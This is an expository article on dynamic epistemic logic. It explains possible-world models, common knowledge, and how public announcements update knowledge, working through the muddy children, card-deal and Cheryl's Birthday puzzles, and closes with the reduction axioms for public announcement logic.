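# Dynamic epistemic logic: modelling how announcements change what agents know

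## What dynamic epistemic logic models, and the concepts it needs

Dynamic epistemic logic is a branch of formal logic that describes how communication changes what people know. It grew out of epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, which describes a fixed situation: which facts hold, who knows them, and what each person knows about what the others know. The dynamic version adds operations that turn one such situation into the next, as when somebody says something aloud. Philosophers, computer scientists and game theorists work on it. They call the parties to an exchange "agents" because they can be players in a card puzzle or programs in a network.

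An example from *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) shows what such a logic has to represent. Ann knows that she and her friend Bob will meet for dinner on the first Sunday of August. On Monday 31 July she e-mails him the date, and he reads the message that evening. Bob now knows about the dinner, and he knows that Ann knows, since the message came from her. But Ann has no sign that Bob has read it, so she does not know that he knows. If she had telephoned him instead, neither would have been uncertain about what the other knew.

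Both friends know the date after either the e-mail or the phone call, so a record of only the date and who knows it would be the same in both cases. It would leave out what each friend knows about the other's knowledge, which matters if Ann has to decide whether to book a table for two. A model therefore has to represent the fact, who knows it, who knows who knows it, and so on without a fixed limit.

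### Possible worlds and what an agent cannot tell apart

The symbol p stands for "there is a dinner on Sunday", K_a p for "Ann knows p", and K_b p for "Bob knows p". Stacking the symbols expresses nested knowledge, so K_a K_b p stands for "Ann knows that Bob knows p".

The standard way to interpret these formulas goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. An agent knows something if it is true in every situation that the agent's information leaves open. Logicians call each such situation a possible world, and it settles every fact the model represents. Three worlds are enough to model the evening of 31 July.

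```
  w1: p  ----Ann----  w2: p  ----Bob----  w3: not p

  w1   dinner is on, Bob has read the e-mail  (the actual world)
  w2   dinner is on, the e-mail lies unread
  w3   there is no dinner, and Ann sent nothing
```

A line labelled with an agent's name joins two worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. Ann did the same thing in w1 and w2 and has heard nothing since, so she cannot tell which one she is in. Bob has no message in w2 or w3, so he cannot tell them apart. Each agent also has a line from every world to itself, which diagrams usually leave out.

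An epistemic model, also called a Kripke model after the logician Saul Kripke, has three parts: a non-empty set of worlds, a relation R_a for each agent a (the lines), and a valuation, which fixes the worlds where each basic fact is true. Truth at a world w then goes clause by clause:

- p is true at w if the valuation makes p true there.
- ¬φ ("not φ") is true at w if φ is not true at w.
- φ ∧ ψ ("φ and ψ") is true at w if both φ and ψ are true at w.
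- K_a φ is true at w if φ is true at every world v that R_a links to w.

The clause for K_a also handles nested formulas, because φ may itself contain a K. We evaluate these from the inside out, so for K_a K_b p at w1 we start with K_b p. At w1 the only world open to Bob is w1 itself, where p is true, so K_b p is true. At w2 he cannot exclude w3, where p is false, so K_b p is false. Since Ann cannot exclude w2 from w1, K_a K_b p is false at w1, even though K_b p is true there.

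| Formula | In words | w1 | w2 | w3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | There is a dinner | true | true | false |
| K_a p | Ann knows it | true | true | false |
| K_b p | Bob knows it | true | false | false |
| K_b K_a p | Bob knows that Ann knows it | true | false | false |
| K_a K_b p | Ann knows that Bob knows it | false | false | false |

The worlds w1 and w2 agree on the only basic fact in the model, but they are distinct because the lines leaving them differ, and so Bob's knowledge differs too. Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss (2009) stress this point in *Epistemic Logic and Information Update*, and add that one can use possible worlds without believing that they exist or that people have them in their heads. The worlds are a modeller's device, and choosing them takes judgement. One could add a fourth, in which the dinner is on and Ann forgot to write, without changing any of the values at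 w1. They check a model by translating plain English sentences into formulas, computing them at the actual world, and seeing whether the answers fit the story. Whatever worlds one picks, the model leaves out a good deal, such as the agents' feelings, their past experience, and their reasons for thinking that these possibilities are the only ones.

### What the standard logic assumes about knowledge and belief

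Nothing so far guarantees that K_a behaves like knowledge. If an agent's relation left out the actual world, the agent could "know" things that are false. Logicians prevent this by putting conditions on the relation, each of which makes a corresponding law hold. Two commonly used sets of laws are S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief.

| Law | In words (for knowledge) | Condition on the relation | S5 | KD45 |
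|---|---|---|---|---|
| K: K_a(φ → ψ) → (K_a φ → K_a ψ) | Agents know what follows from what they know | none | yes | yes |
| T: K_a φ → φ | What an agent knows is true | every world links to itself | yes | no |
| D: K_a φ → ¬K_a ¬φ | No agent knows both a thing and its opposite | every world links to some world | yes (from T) | yes |
| 4: K_a φ → K_a K_a φ | Agents know what they know | two steps can always be made in one | yes | yes |
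| 5: ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ | Agents know what they do not know | two worlds linked from the same world link to each other | yes | yes |

Law 4 holds when Ann can reach in one step whatever she can reach in two. If she knows φ at w, then φ is true at every world one step away along her lines. By the condition, φ is also true at every world two steps away. So K_a φ is true at every world one step away, which is what K_a K_a φ requires at w. The dinner model illustrates law 5 at w2. Bob does not know p at w2 or w3, the only worlds he considers possible there, so he knows that he does not know p.

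When T, 4 and 5 all hold, each agent's lines divide the worlds into separate cells. The agent knows which cell contains the actual world but cannot tell apart the worlds within it. Ann's cells are {w1, w2} and {w3}; Bob's are {w1} and {w2, w3}. Game theorists usually start from the cells and call the result a partition model.

No human being lives up to S5. Its agents know every theorem of logic and every consequence of what they know, a property with the name logical omniscience. Baltag and colleagues compare the idealisation to the physics of motion on a frictionless plane, and they offer a practical defence for it too. Somebody planning against an opponent does well to assume that the opponent has worked out everything there is to work out. (The same assumption about one's own allies is rash.)

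Law 5 has also drawn objections, and Hintikka never accepted it for knowledge. Baltag and colleagues describe two children, one muddy and one clean, who hear a parent say that at least one of them is muddy. The muddy child sees a clean face and can tell that she is muddy, but she lies and says that she does not know. The clean child wrongly concludes that he is muddy too. He does not know his own state but is sure that he does, which is impossible for an S5 agent. The objection seems sound as a point about human knowledge, and S5 is safest where nobody has misled anybody. Still, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) gives S5 as the common logic of knowledge and KD45 as the common logic of belief.

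For belief, B_a replaces K_a in these laws, and the truth clause stays the same except that the links become one-way arrows. Suppose Ann takes it for granted that Bob reads his mail promptly. Her belief arrows from both w1 and w2 then lead only to w1. At w2 she mistakenly believes that Bob knows about the dinner. At w1 she believes the same thing and is right, but she still does not know it, because her information does not exclude w2. Her mistake at w2 is possible because law T is dropped for belief. A KD45 agent can therefore believe a falsehood, but law D prevents it from believing a contradiction. In a model with both knowledge and belief, every belief arrow must run along one of the same agent's knowledge links, so that agents believe whatever they know.

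### Knowledge in groups

The simplest kind of group knowledge is "everyone knows φ", written E φ, which means K_a φ and K_b φ and so on for every agent in the group. At w1, everyone knows about the dinner.

Common knowledge, written C φ, requires much more: everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on without end. The model replaces this infinite list with a single condition on paths. C φ is true at w if φ is true at every world reachable from w by following any agents' lines, in any order, for any finite number of steps. In the dinner model, Ann's line leads from w1 to w2, and Bob's line leads from w2 to w3, where p is false, so the dinner is not common knowledge at w1. The path has two steps, which matches the level at which the list first fails: everyone knows p, but not everyone knows that everyone knows p. If Bob replies and Ann reads his answer, the failure only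 moves to a later level, since Bob cannot tell whether she has read it.

Baltag and colleagues use traffic law to show why the higher levels matter. If a government switches the driving side from left to right and only one man finds out, he is safer breaking the new law. Even after an announcement in the press, drivers who have heard the news will hesitate, because they cannot be sure what the others know. The roads become safe once the following condition holds: the law says to drive on the right, and everyone knows that this whole condition holds. Some writers define common knowledge by a circular condition of this kind, and others define it by the infinite list. The two definitions agree in epistemic models.

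Agents can have common knowledge without an announcement. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Ann and Bob each receive a red or white card and look only at their own. There are four worlds, one for each combination of colours. In all four, each player knows the colour of their own card, so it is common knowledge that they each know this before anyone speaks.

Distributed knowledge is what the members of a group would know if they pooled everything each of them knows. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, agents a and b are about to visit a friend. Agent a knows that the friend is at home or at work, and agent b knows that the friend is at work or at the cafe. Neither knows where to go, but together they do, because "at work" is the only possibility that both of them leave open. In general, a group has distributed knowledge of φ at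 w if φ is true at every world that no member can tell apart from w.

A group cannot always reach its distributed knowledge by talking. Suppose Ann has not written yet, and knows that there is a dinner and that Bob does not know about it. This whole statement is distributed knowledge between the two, since Ann knows it. But once she shares it with Bob, he knows about the dinner, so the statement is no longer true.

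### Where the logic came from

Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) founded modern epistemic logic, although Hintikka credited his teacher Georg Henrik von Wright. The book already touches on change, since Hintikka noticed that telling someone a true statement can make it false.

The concept of common knowledge developed separately. The philosopher David Lewis made it central to *Convention* (1969), and the game theorist Robert Aumann gave it a mathematical form in 1976. The sociologist Morris Friedell also published on the idea in 1969, though Baltag and colleagues note that his paper is not well known in the field. In the 1980s computer scientists used both lines of work to reason about networks of machines, each with partial information about the whole. They represented change as the passing of time in a system whose possible histories the modeller specifies in advance.

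Jan Plaza made communication part of the logical language. In Plaza's own account, *Dynamic epistemic logics*, earlier logics of knowledge could describe states of knowledge but not how communication changes them. *Logics of Public Communications* (Plaza, 1989) introduced a connective for "α is true, and after an honest public communication of α, β is true". The formula ⟨φ!⟩ψ now expresses this idea. The more usual [φ!]ψ means that if φ is true, then ψ holds after somebody has truthfully announced φ to everyone. An announcement deletes the worlds where the announced statement is false.

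Few people can have read "Logics of public communications" when it came out, because it appeared in the poster-session proceedings of a conference. In *Comments to 'logics of public communications'*, van Ditmarsch (2007) admits to never having seen the widely cited volume. *Synthese* reprinted the paper in 2007.

Jelle Gerbrandy and Willem Groeneveld developed a similar logic without knowing of Plaza's. They came from the study of meaning in natural language, where some theorists treat the meaning of a sentence as the change it makes to a hearer's information. Their logic, published in *Reasoning about Information Change* (Gerbrandy and Groeneveld, 1997), differs from Plaza's in two ways that mattered later. It lets agents take in false information, which makes it closer to a logic of belief, and it covers messages that reach only some of the group while the rest suspect nothing.

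*The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions* (Baltag, Moss and Solecki, 1998) introduced the framework that most of the field now uses. It models uncertainty about what is happening in the same way as uncertainty about what is true, by linking the possible events that an agent cannot tell apart, just as one links possible worlds. In one of its scenarios, two children whisper while a third pretends to sleep, and the third cannot tell whether they exchanged anything. The system also includes common knowledge, which Plaza's paper defines but leaves out of its formal language. The intended journal version, *Logics for Epistemic Actions* (Baltag, Moss and Solecki, 2022), was largely complete in 2004 but came out eighteen years later.

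### Four assumptions in a public announcement

A public announcement is the simplest event in this family of logics, and it is simple because it assumes a great deal:

1. The statement is true.
2. Everyone hears it, and everyone sees that everyone hears it.
3. Everyone accepts it.
4. Nothing is said about why the speaker made it.

Plaza requires slightly more than the truth condition in the list, because an honest speaker knows a statement before making it. When agent i announces φ, the update therefore removes every world where i does not know φ, even if φ is true there. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out that without a rule like this, a player in a game with hidden cards could name a card she has never seen, as long as she happened to be right.

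Plaza illustrates the assumption about hearing with a statement made aloud in a conference room where all the agents are present. Sending each agent a separate e-mail would deliver the same sentence but would not meet the condition, for the same reason that Ann remained unsure about Bob. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that the assumption about acceptance is unrealistic in many everyday situations, where listeners weigh what they hear and sometimes reject it.

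These models do not represent the source of information or a speaker's motives. Baltag and colleagues consider two people and a coin in a closed box. The resulting model is the same whether the two open the box together and see heads or somebody outside shouts that the coin lies heads up. The models also leave out what the same speaker would have said if the coin had shown tails. When Ann tells Bob that her card is red, the modelled Bob learns the colour but infers nothing from her choice to mention it.

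The next three sections keep all four assumptions. Later sections drop them one at a time to cover messages that reach only part of the group, speakers who lie, listeners who doubt what they hear, and speakers who choose what to say based on the effect they want.

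## Building a model and computing a public announcement

With all four assumptions in force, working out the effect of an announcement is a routine calculation:

1. List the worlds, one for each way things could be that the story leaves open.
2. Draw each agent's links, joining two worlds whenever the agent has the same information in both.
3. Mark the actual world, if the story fixes it.
4. Evaluate the announced formula in every world.
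5. Delete the worlds where it is false, along with every link that ends in one of them.
6. Evaluate the question in what remains.

If somebody speaks again, go back to step 4 with the reduced model.

Galimullin's *DEL Essentials* illustrates these steps with a card game. Alice, Bob and Carol each draw one card from a pack of three: a heart (H), a spade (S) and a club (C). They look only at their own cards. Alice has the heart, Bob the spade and Carol the club. The six possible deals are written here in the order Alice, Bob, Carol.

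```
  worlds   HSC (actual)   HCS   SHC   SCH   CHS   CSH

  Alice    HSC-HCS   SHC-SCH   CHS-CSH
  Bob      HSC-CSH   HCS-SCH   SHC-CHS
  Carol    HSC-SHC   HCS-CHS   SCH-CSH
```

Alice now says that she does not have the club. This is false at CHS and CSH, so the announcement removes those two worlds and leaves four. Bob's only link from HSC led to CSH, so he now knows the whole deal. Carol learns nothing new about the cards, because she holds the club herself and still cannot tell HSC from SHC. But Bob knows the deal in both of those worlds, so Carol knows that he knows it. Alice does not know this, because she cannot rule out HCS, where Bob still has a link to SCH.

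Bob then says that he knows Carol has the club. This is true at HSC and SHC and false at the other two worlds. The announcement removes those two worlds, so Alice now knows the deal as well, and only Carol is still unsure.

Which player learns the deal depends on which card Alice says she does not hold. *Inferentialist Public Announcement Logic* (2024) uses the same game with numbered cards, but there the speaker says she does not hold Bob's card, so the third player works out the deal.

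### The truth clause

The formal definition follows the same steps. Let M be an epistemic model, and let M|φ be what remains of M after an announcement of φ. The worlds of M|φ are the worlds of M where φ is true. Two of them have a link for agent a exactly if they had one before, and every basic fact keeps its old value, since talking about the world does not change it. Then:

- [φ!]ψ is true at w in M if φ is false at w in M, or ψ is true at w in M|φ.
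- ⟨φ!⟩ψ is true at w in M if φ is true at w in M, and ψ is true at w in M|φ.

The two operators are duals, so ⟨φ!⟩ψ is equivalent to ¬[φ!]¬ψ. The formula [φ!]¬ψ is true at w if φ is false at w or if ¬ψ is true at w after the announcement. Its negation is therefore true at w when φ is true at w and ψ is true there after the announcement.

If φ is false at w, then w is not among the worlds of M|φ, so ψ cannot be evaluated there. The definition then counts [φ!]ψ as vacuously true, whatever ψ is. At CHS, where Alice holds the club, it is true that Bob knows the deal after she truthfully denies having it, and also true that he does not. This convention does no harm, because nobody can truthfully announce a falsehood, but it can mislead a modeller, since a check that [φ!]ψ holds may succeed only because φ was false. A modeller can use ⟨φ!⟩ψ to confirm that the announcement could have been made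 and would have had the result ψ.

It is also easy to confuse [φ!]ψ with the plain conditional φ → ψ. Van Ditmarsch (2025), in *Muddy Waters*, gives a short example of the difference. The conditional p → K_a p is not a law, since plenty of facts are unknown to a. But [p!]K_a p is a law, because here K_a p concerns the situation after everyone has heard p. (The same does not hold for the statements Hintikka noticed, which become false when told.)

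An S5 agent remains an S5 agent when worlds are deleted. Each surviving world keeps its link to itself, and the conditions behind laws 4 and 5 also still hold. Deletion can make beliefs inconsistent, however, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. If an agent is wrong about something, its belief arrows may lead only to worlds that the announcement deletes. The agent then has no arrows left, so it believes everything, including contradictions.

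### Three muddy children

The standard exercise is the muddy children puzzle. Three children, a, b and c, can each see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them has a muddy forehead, then repeatedly asks those who know whether they are muddy to step forward. Suppose all three are muddy.

Each of the three children, a, b and c, is either muddy (1) or clean (0), which gives eight worlds. In the world 110, for example, a and b are muddy and c is clean. A child's links join worlds that differ only in her own digit.

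```
  a   000-100   010-110   001-101   011-111
  b   000-010   100-110   001-011   101-111
  c   000-001   100-101   010-011   110-111
```

The father's statement is m_a ∨ m_b ∨ m_c, where m_a stands for "a is muddy" and ∨ for "or". It is false only at 000, so seven worlds remain. At 100, child a has lost her only link to another world, which was to 000. If she were the only muddy child, she would see two clean faces and know that she is muddy.

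He makes his request, and nobody steps forward, which corresponds to the statement N that no child knows whether she is muddy. N is false at 100, 010 and 001, where the one muddy child knows she is muddy, and true at the other four worlds. At 110, for instance, a cannot exclude 010, b cannot exclude 100, and c cannot exclude 111.

Nobody steps forward after the second request either, so we announce N again, this time in the four-world model. At 110, child a used to have a link to 010, but that world is gone, so she knows that she is muddy. N is therefore false at 110, and likewise at 101 and 011. Removing these three worlds leaves only 111, where all three children know that they are muddy, and they step forward at the third request.

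| Worlds | Father's statement | N, first request | N, second request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | false | – | – |
| 100, 010, 001 | true | false | – |
| 110, 101, 011 | true | true | false |
| 111 | true | true | true |
| Worlds left afterwards | 7 | 4 | 1 |

If exactly two children are muddy, say a and b, the calculation is the same up to the second request, when the worlds 110, 101, 011 and 111 remain and 110 is the actual one. Children a and b know that they are muddy, so they step forward, while c still cannot tell 110 from 111. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* treats their stepping forward as an announcement of ¬N, that some child knows. N is true at 111 and false at the other three worlds, so this announcement removes 111. No links remain, so c knows that she is clean and steps forward at the third request. Someone who hears only that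 no children moved at the first request, some at the second and the rest at the third can conclude that two were muddy, but not which two.

If m children are muddy, the muddy ones step forward at request m and the clean ones at request m + 1. Van Ditmarsch (2026) proves this by induction in *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle*. A child who sees m muddy faces knows that there are either m or m + 1 muddy children. If there were m, all m would step forward at request m. When they do not, she concludes that she is muddy too. The clean children step forward only because the father asks who knows *whether* they are muddy, rather than who knows *that* they are muddy.

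Halpern and Moses prove in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* that without the father's statement the muddy children never find out they are muddy, even when two or more are muddy and every child can already see mud. In the eight-world model, every child has a link from each world to another world, so N is true everywhere, and announcing it deletes no worlds however often the father asks.

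### Why standing still is an announcement

When no child steps forward, the calculation treats this like a spoken sentence. This is legitimate because it meets the same conditions: all the children see it at the same moment, and all of them see that the others see it. It has the definite content N because of the rule that a child steps forward if and only if she knows. Galimullin notes that public announcements need not be speech acts and can also be acts of publishing or posting.

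Without the father's request, standing still would not convey this information. The request also synchronises the children's reasoning. In mathematician J. E. Littlewood's 1953 version, three ladies in a railway carriage all have dirty faces and are all laughing. One of them reasons that if her own face were clean, the second lady would realise that the third was laughing at her. Van Ditmarsch asks why the other two, who are equally good at logic, do not reach the same conclusion, and in what order the three should stop laughing. Littlewood's story leaves this open, but a repeated request settles it by fixing when each child's conclusion, or lack of one, becomes visible to the rest.

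The content N also depends on everyone following the rule and being known to follow it. The model excludes a child who knows she is muddy but prefers to stay where she is. Deliberate silence needs a different treatment, which comes later.

### Who makes the announcement

The same sentence can delete different worlds depending on who says it. In the earlier example, Ann and Bob each hold a red or a white card and see only their own. The world where Ann's card is red and Bob's is white is written rw. Suppose both cards are red, and someone outside the game truthfully announces that Ann and Bob do not both have white cards. The announcement deletes only ww. Bob, who has a red card, still cannot tell rr from wr, so he learns nothing about Ann's card.

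If Ann herself says "We do not both have white cards", the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy models her remark as K_a φ, following Plaza's requirement that a speaker know what she announces. If Ann had a white card, she could not know this, because Bob's card might be white too. K_a φ is therefore false at wr as well as at ww. Her remark removes both worlds, which is the same effect as saying "I have a red card", and Bob concludes that her card is red.

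Since knowledge implies truth, announcing K_a φ deletes every world that announcing φ deletes, and sometimes more. The two announcements have the same effect if a knows φ wherever φ is true. Players always know their own cards, so the distinction made no difference when Alice denied having the club.

In the muddy children puzzle, it makes a large difference whether the speaker is one of the agents in the model. The father is not, and his statement deletes only 000. Suppose instead that child a says "At least one of us is muddy". She knows this only if she can see mud on b or c, so the announcement deletes 100 as well as 000. If all three are muddy again, nobody steps forward at the first request. This deletes the worlds where N is false, which are 010 and 110, where b knows, and 001 and 101, where c knows. Only 011 and 111 remain. Children b and c now know that they are muddy and step forward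 at the second request, a round earlier than before. But a can never tell 011 from 111, because b and c behave identically in both. Van Ditmarsch reaches the same result by a different route in a survey of initial announcements that fail to solve the puzzle. If the announcement only separates the pair 000 and 100 from the other six worlds, a never learns whether she is muddy.

An unsigned message falls between these cases. *Anonymous Public Announcements* (Ågotnes, Galimullin and colleagues, 2025) describes agents who enter a classroom and find φ written on the blackboard by one of them. They learn more than φ, because they know that one of them knew it, but less than K_a φ for any particular a. Announcing "somebody here knows φ" does not capture the event, because the writer knows who wrote the message and the others may not. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore build a model whose worlds record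 who wrote the message as well as the original facts. One old world can become several new ones, so deleting worlds is not enough to compute the update.

### Which children step forward, or only whether any do

In the two-muddy case, the calculation above used only the fact that some child stepped forward, but the children in the story also see who it is. The difference doesn't matter in the standard puzzle, though Van Ditmarsch shows that it can matter after other initial announcements.

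Suppose the father tells the children that one of three things is true: nobody is muddy, only a is muddy, or only a and b are. The model has the worlds 000, 100 and 110. Child a cannot tell 000 from 100, and b cannot tell 100 from 110.

| World | Who knows whether she is muddy | Does anybody know? |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | b and c | yes |
| 100 | c | yes |
| 110 | a and c | yes |

When the father makes his first request, a different set of children steps forward in each world. Child a watches b, who steps forward at 000 but not at 100. Child b watches a, who steps forward at 110 but not at 100. After this round, every child knows her own state, so they all step forward at the second request.

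Suppose the children have their eyes shut, and the father reports only whether anybody moved. Somebody moves in all three worlds, so his report deletes none of them. However many times he repeats the request, a and b will learn nothing from it.

Similarly, if he had instead told the children that the actual world was one of the five his initial statement excludes, they would all step forward by the third request, provided they could see who moved. If they kept their eyes shut, the links from 001 to 101 to 111 would always remain.

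Modelling what the children see requires a separate formula for each set of children who might step forward, so three children require eight formulas. For example, the formula for the set containing only c is that c knows whether she is muddy, but a and b do not know whether they are. Exactly one of the eight is true at any world, and that is the one to announce. Van Ditmarsch, who had taught the puzzle for years, says he was somewhat surprised that the two formalisations differ. The version that names the children is more faithful and should be the default wherever the agents can see one another act.

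### A riddle whose only clue is that it has an answer

Van Ditmarsch makes this comparison before introducing a stranger puzzle, which the mathematician Gerhard Woeginger wrote for the 2013 Advent calendar of the Berlin research centre MATH+. Santa Claus puts a coloured hat on each of 126 gnomes. Each gnome sees every hat but his own, and nobody has told the gnomes which colours exist. Santa will ring a bell every five minutes, and any gnome who has worked out the colour of his own hat must leave at the next ring. A gnome called Atto objects that it may be impossible to work this out, for instance if all the hats have different colours. Santa replies that he has chosen the colours so that every gnome can work out his own during the game.

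That reply is the only clue, and it is enough. Suppose some gnome were the only one with a hat of his colour. He would have no way to exclude another colour that he cannot see, and would never leave. Since Santa has promised that everyone can succeed, there is no such gnome, and every colour occurs at least twice. A gnome who sees exactly one crimson hat therefore knows that his own must be crimson, and leaves at the first ring together with the gnome he was looking at. If a colour has three wearers, each of them sees two. When those two stay at the first ring, each wearer knows that there is a third, and all three leave at the second. In general, a colour with n + 1 wearers leaves at ring n. (The last group can be quicker. With two white hats, two black and eight pink, the pink gnomes leave at ring 2, as soon as no other colour is possible.)

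The riddle asks for the number of the last ring. Woeginger describes who leaves at each of the first thirteen rings, and by the rule above those groups total 89 gnomes, which leaves 37. Nobody leaves at seven of the rings, and four of those have already passed. With three more such rings to come, the remaining 37 gnomes can only leave as a group of 18 at ring 17 and a group of 19 at ring 18, so the answer is 18.

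To formalise the riddle, van Ditmarsch uses 127 colours, one more than there are gnomes, so that a gnome would be unsure of his hat's colour even if he knew that all the hats were different. The model has one world for each way of distributing the colours. The announcement "every colour that occurs does so at least twice" is an ordinary formula, and the calculation works as it does for the children.

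Santa's actual words are harder to translate, because their truth depends on what the gnomes can work out after hearing them. One way to translate them is to find a set of worlds such that the gnomes all eventually learn their colours once they know the actual world is in the set. Too many sets have this property, including any set with just one world, even one where all the hats differ, because the gnomes would then know everything. Van Ditmarsch therefore adds two conditions. Swapping one colour for another must not take a world out of the set, because Santa mentioned no particular colours, and the set must be the largest one that qualifies. Logicians call such a set a greatest fixpoint. In a small version with three wearers and four colours, it contains only the four worlds, out of 64, where all three hats match.

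### Common mistakes and how to notice them

The usual sign of a missing world is that an informative statement deletes no worlds. With three muddy children, the model needs 000 even though every child can see that it is not the actual world, because the model must also represent what the children think about each other. At 111, a considers 011 possible, where b would consider 001 possible, where c would consider 000 possible. Without 000, the father's statement would be true in all seven remaining worlds, and the children would seem able to solve the puzzle without him.

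If nobody learns anything from an announcement when somebody should, the model may contain too many worlds. Agents often share background knowledge that isn't stated in the story. For example, a modeller who forgets that the pack contains only one card of each suit will include deals with two hearts. Bob will then still not know what Alice has after she denies having the club.

Step 4 must be complete before step 5 begins, because deleting worlds before evaluating the formula everywhere can remove the actual world, or every world. In the seven-world model, for example, deleting 100 as soon as N turns out false there leaves child b with no link from 110 to another world. N is then false at 110 too, and the deletions spread until no worlds remain.

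Statements in the past tense can have the same effect. In the Cheryl's Birthday puzzle, Cheryl lists ten dates: 15, 16 and 19 May; 17 and 18 June; 14 and 16 July; and 14, 15 and 17 August. She whispers the month of her birthday to Albert and the day to Bernard. Albert says that he does not know the date and knows that Bernard does not either. This deletes every date in May and June, because May includes the 19th and June the 18th, which each appear only once in the list and would have told Bernard the answer. Bernard replies, "I didn't know originally, but now I do." If both halves are evaluated in the current model, they contradict each other and all five remaining dates are deleted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead evaluates the first half in the original model, where it is true of all five. The second half deletes 14 July and 14 August. Albert then says that he knows too,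 which leaves only 16 July.

The actual world also disappears if an agent makes a mistake that the model does not allow for. Van Ditmarsch describes a case in which only Anne is muddy but she fails to step forward at the first request. The others, Bill and Cath, each wrongly conclude that they are muddy and step forward at the second. In the model, N was false at the actual world, so treating it as a truthful announcement deleted that world.

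A model can also predict the wrong behaviour, with no visible fault, if it treats an event as a public announcement when it was not one. Van Ditmarsch imagines that the father, instead of speaking, gives each child a private envelope with the same message inside. Anne and Bill are muddy, and all the children receive their envelopes before the first request. After a public announcement, Anne and Bill would step forward at the second request. But with the envelopes, Anne cannot be sure that Bill had his in time, so she can infer nothing from his standing still, and no child ever steps forward. In another of his examples, the facts change after the announcement. The father announces that somebody is muddy and then empties a bucket of water over Anne. She steps forward at the first request because everyone knows she is now clean, and Bill can no longer infer anything from her move.

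The hardest modelling mistake to notice is an unintended assumption. Artemov (2022), in *Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic*, gives the example of a coin that lies heads up, where Alice sees the coin and Bob does not. Students usually draw two worlds, heads and tails, with a link between them for Bob. In that model, Bob knows that Alice knows which side is up, and Alice knows that Bob does not, but neither follows from the description. A single model determines the answer to every question about who knows what. Artemov proves that a description has an exact model only if it also determines all of these answers, and most descriptions leave some of them open.

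The muddy children puzzle is an exception. Artemov shows that the eight-world model is exact, provided the story makes it common knowledge that each child knows the others' state but not her own. If the father instead says exactly how many children are muddy, and the story doesn't specify what they knew about themselves beforehand, no single starting model is right. The answer still follows by ordinary reasoning, because a child who sees the announced number of muddy faces must be clean, and one who sees one fewer must be muddy.

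The remedy is to write the assumptions as formulas and check that the answer does not depend on the particular model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does this for Cheryl's Birthday, with four assumptions that must be common knowledge between Albert and Bernard. The birthday is on the list and no listed date is excluded in advance; the dates are all different; Albert knows only the month; and Bernard knows only the day. Every model that satisfies all four in every world gives 16 July.

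## Proving what follows from an announcement, and what the computation costs

The calculations so far evaluate a formula in one model, which logicians call model checking. The result holds for that model, but another model may fit the story equally well and give a different answer. The stronger claim about Cheryl's Birthday was that every model satisfying the four assumptions gives 16 July. Establishing this requires a proof, because there are infinitely many such models and they can't all be checked one at a time.

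A formula is valid if it is true at every world of every model. For S5 knowledge without announcements, the laws K, T, 4 and 5, together with propositional logic and two rules, are enough to prove every valid formula. One rule infers ψ from φ and φ → ψ, and the other infers K_a φ once φ has a proof. Public announcement logic adds four reduction axioms and the rule that a proved formula also holds after any announcement.

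### The four reduction axioms

The symbol ↔ means that the two sides are true at exactly the same worlds.

| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| 1. [φ!]p ↔ (φ → p), for a basic fact p | Announcing φ leaves the basic facts as they were |
| 2. [φ!](ψ ∧ χ) ↔ ([φ!]ψ ∧ [φ!]χ) | Two things both hold afterwards if each of them does |
| 3. [φ!]¬ψ ↔ (φ → ¬[φ!]ψ) | ψ is false afterwards if announcing φ, when φ is true, does not make ψ true |
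| 4. [φ!]K_a ψ ↔ (φ → K_a [φ!]ψ) | Agent a knows ψ afterwards if, when φ is true, a already knows that announcing φ would make ψ true |

The condition "φ →" on the right-hand sides covers the worlds where φ is false. In those worlds, every claim about what holds after the announcement is vacuously true.

Axiom 4 relates what an agent will know after an announcement to what the agent knows before it. After the announcement, a's links lead only to worlds where φ was true, so a knows ψ if ψ holds afterwards at all of those worlds. The right-hand side covers every world a considered possible beforehand, but the extra worlds make no difference because [φ!]ψ is vacuously true wherever φ is false. In the card game, Bob holds the spade, and when Alice denies having the club, he learns that she has the heart. By axiom 4, he knew before she spoke that if she truthfully denied having the club, she would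 have the heart.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the axioms to rewrite the claim that, after an announcement that Bob knows p, p is true and Ann knows it:

```
  [K_b p!](p ∧ K_a p)
  ↔  [K_b p!]p ∧ [K_b p!]K_a p                     axiom 2
  ↔  (K_b p → p) ∧ [K_b p!]K_a p                   axiom 1
  ↔  (K_b p → p) ∧ (K_b p → K_a [K_b p!]p)         axiom 4
  ↔  (K_b p → p) ∧ (K_b p → K_a (K_b p → p))       axiom 1
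```

The last line contains no announcements, so we can check it using only the laws of knowledge. K_b p → p is an instance of law T, and Ann knows it because S5 agents know every law. Both halves are therefore valid, and so is the original claim. With belief in place of knowledge, the same steps give (B_b p → p) ∧ (B_b p → B_a (B_b p → p)), which is not valid. Bob may be wrong about p, and Ann comes to believe p only if she already believed that p is true if Bob believes it.

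### What the reduction theorem shows

Each step moves the announcement operator onto a shorter formula, until it is directly in front of a basic fact and axiom 1 removes it. If one announcement contains another, we start with the innermost. Every formula of public announcement logic is therefore provably equivalent to one without announcements, a result called the reduction theorem.

Plaza was the first to observe that announcements add no expressive power to the plain logic of knowledge. Any claim about the situation after an announcement is equivalent to some claim about the situation before it.

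The theorem also gives a short proof of completeness, meaning that the axioms prove every valid formula. If φ is valid, its announcement-free equivalent is valid too, so the plain logic of knowledge proves it. Since the reduction axioms prove the two equivalent, they prove φ as well. Kooi's *Expressivity and completeness for public update logics via reduction axioms* develops this into a general method and applies it to public events that change the facts. The method fails if the language includes common knowledge, because announcements then add expressive power, as Baltag and colleagues proved.

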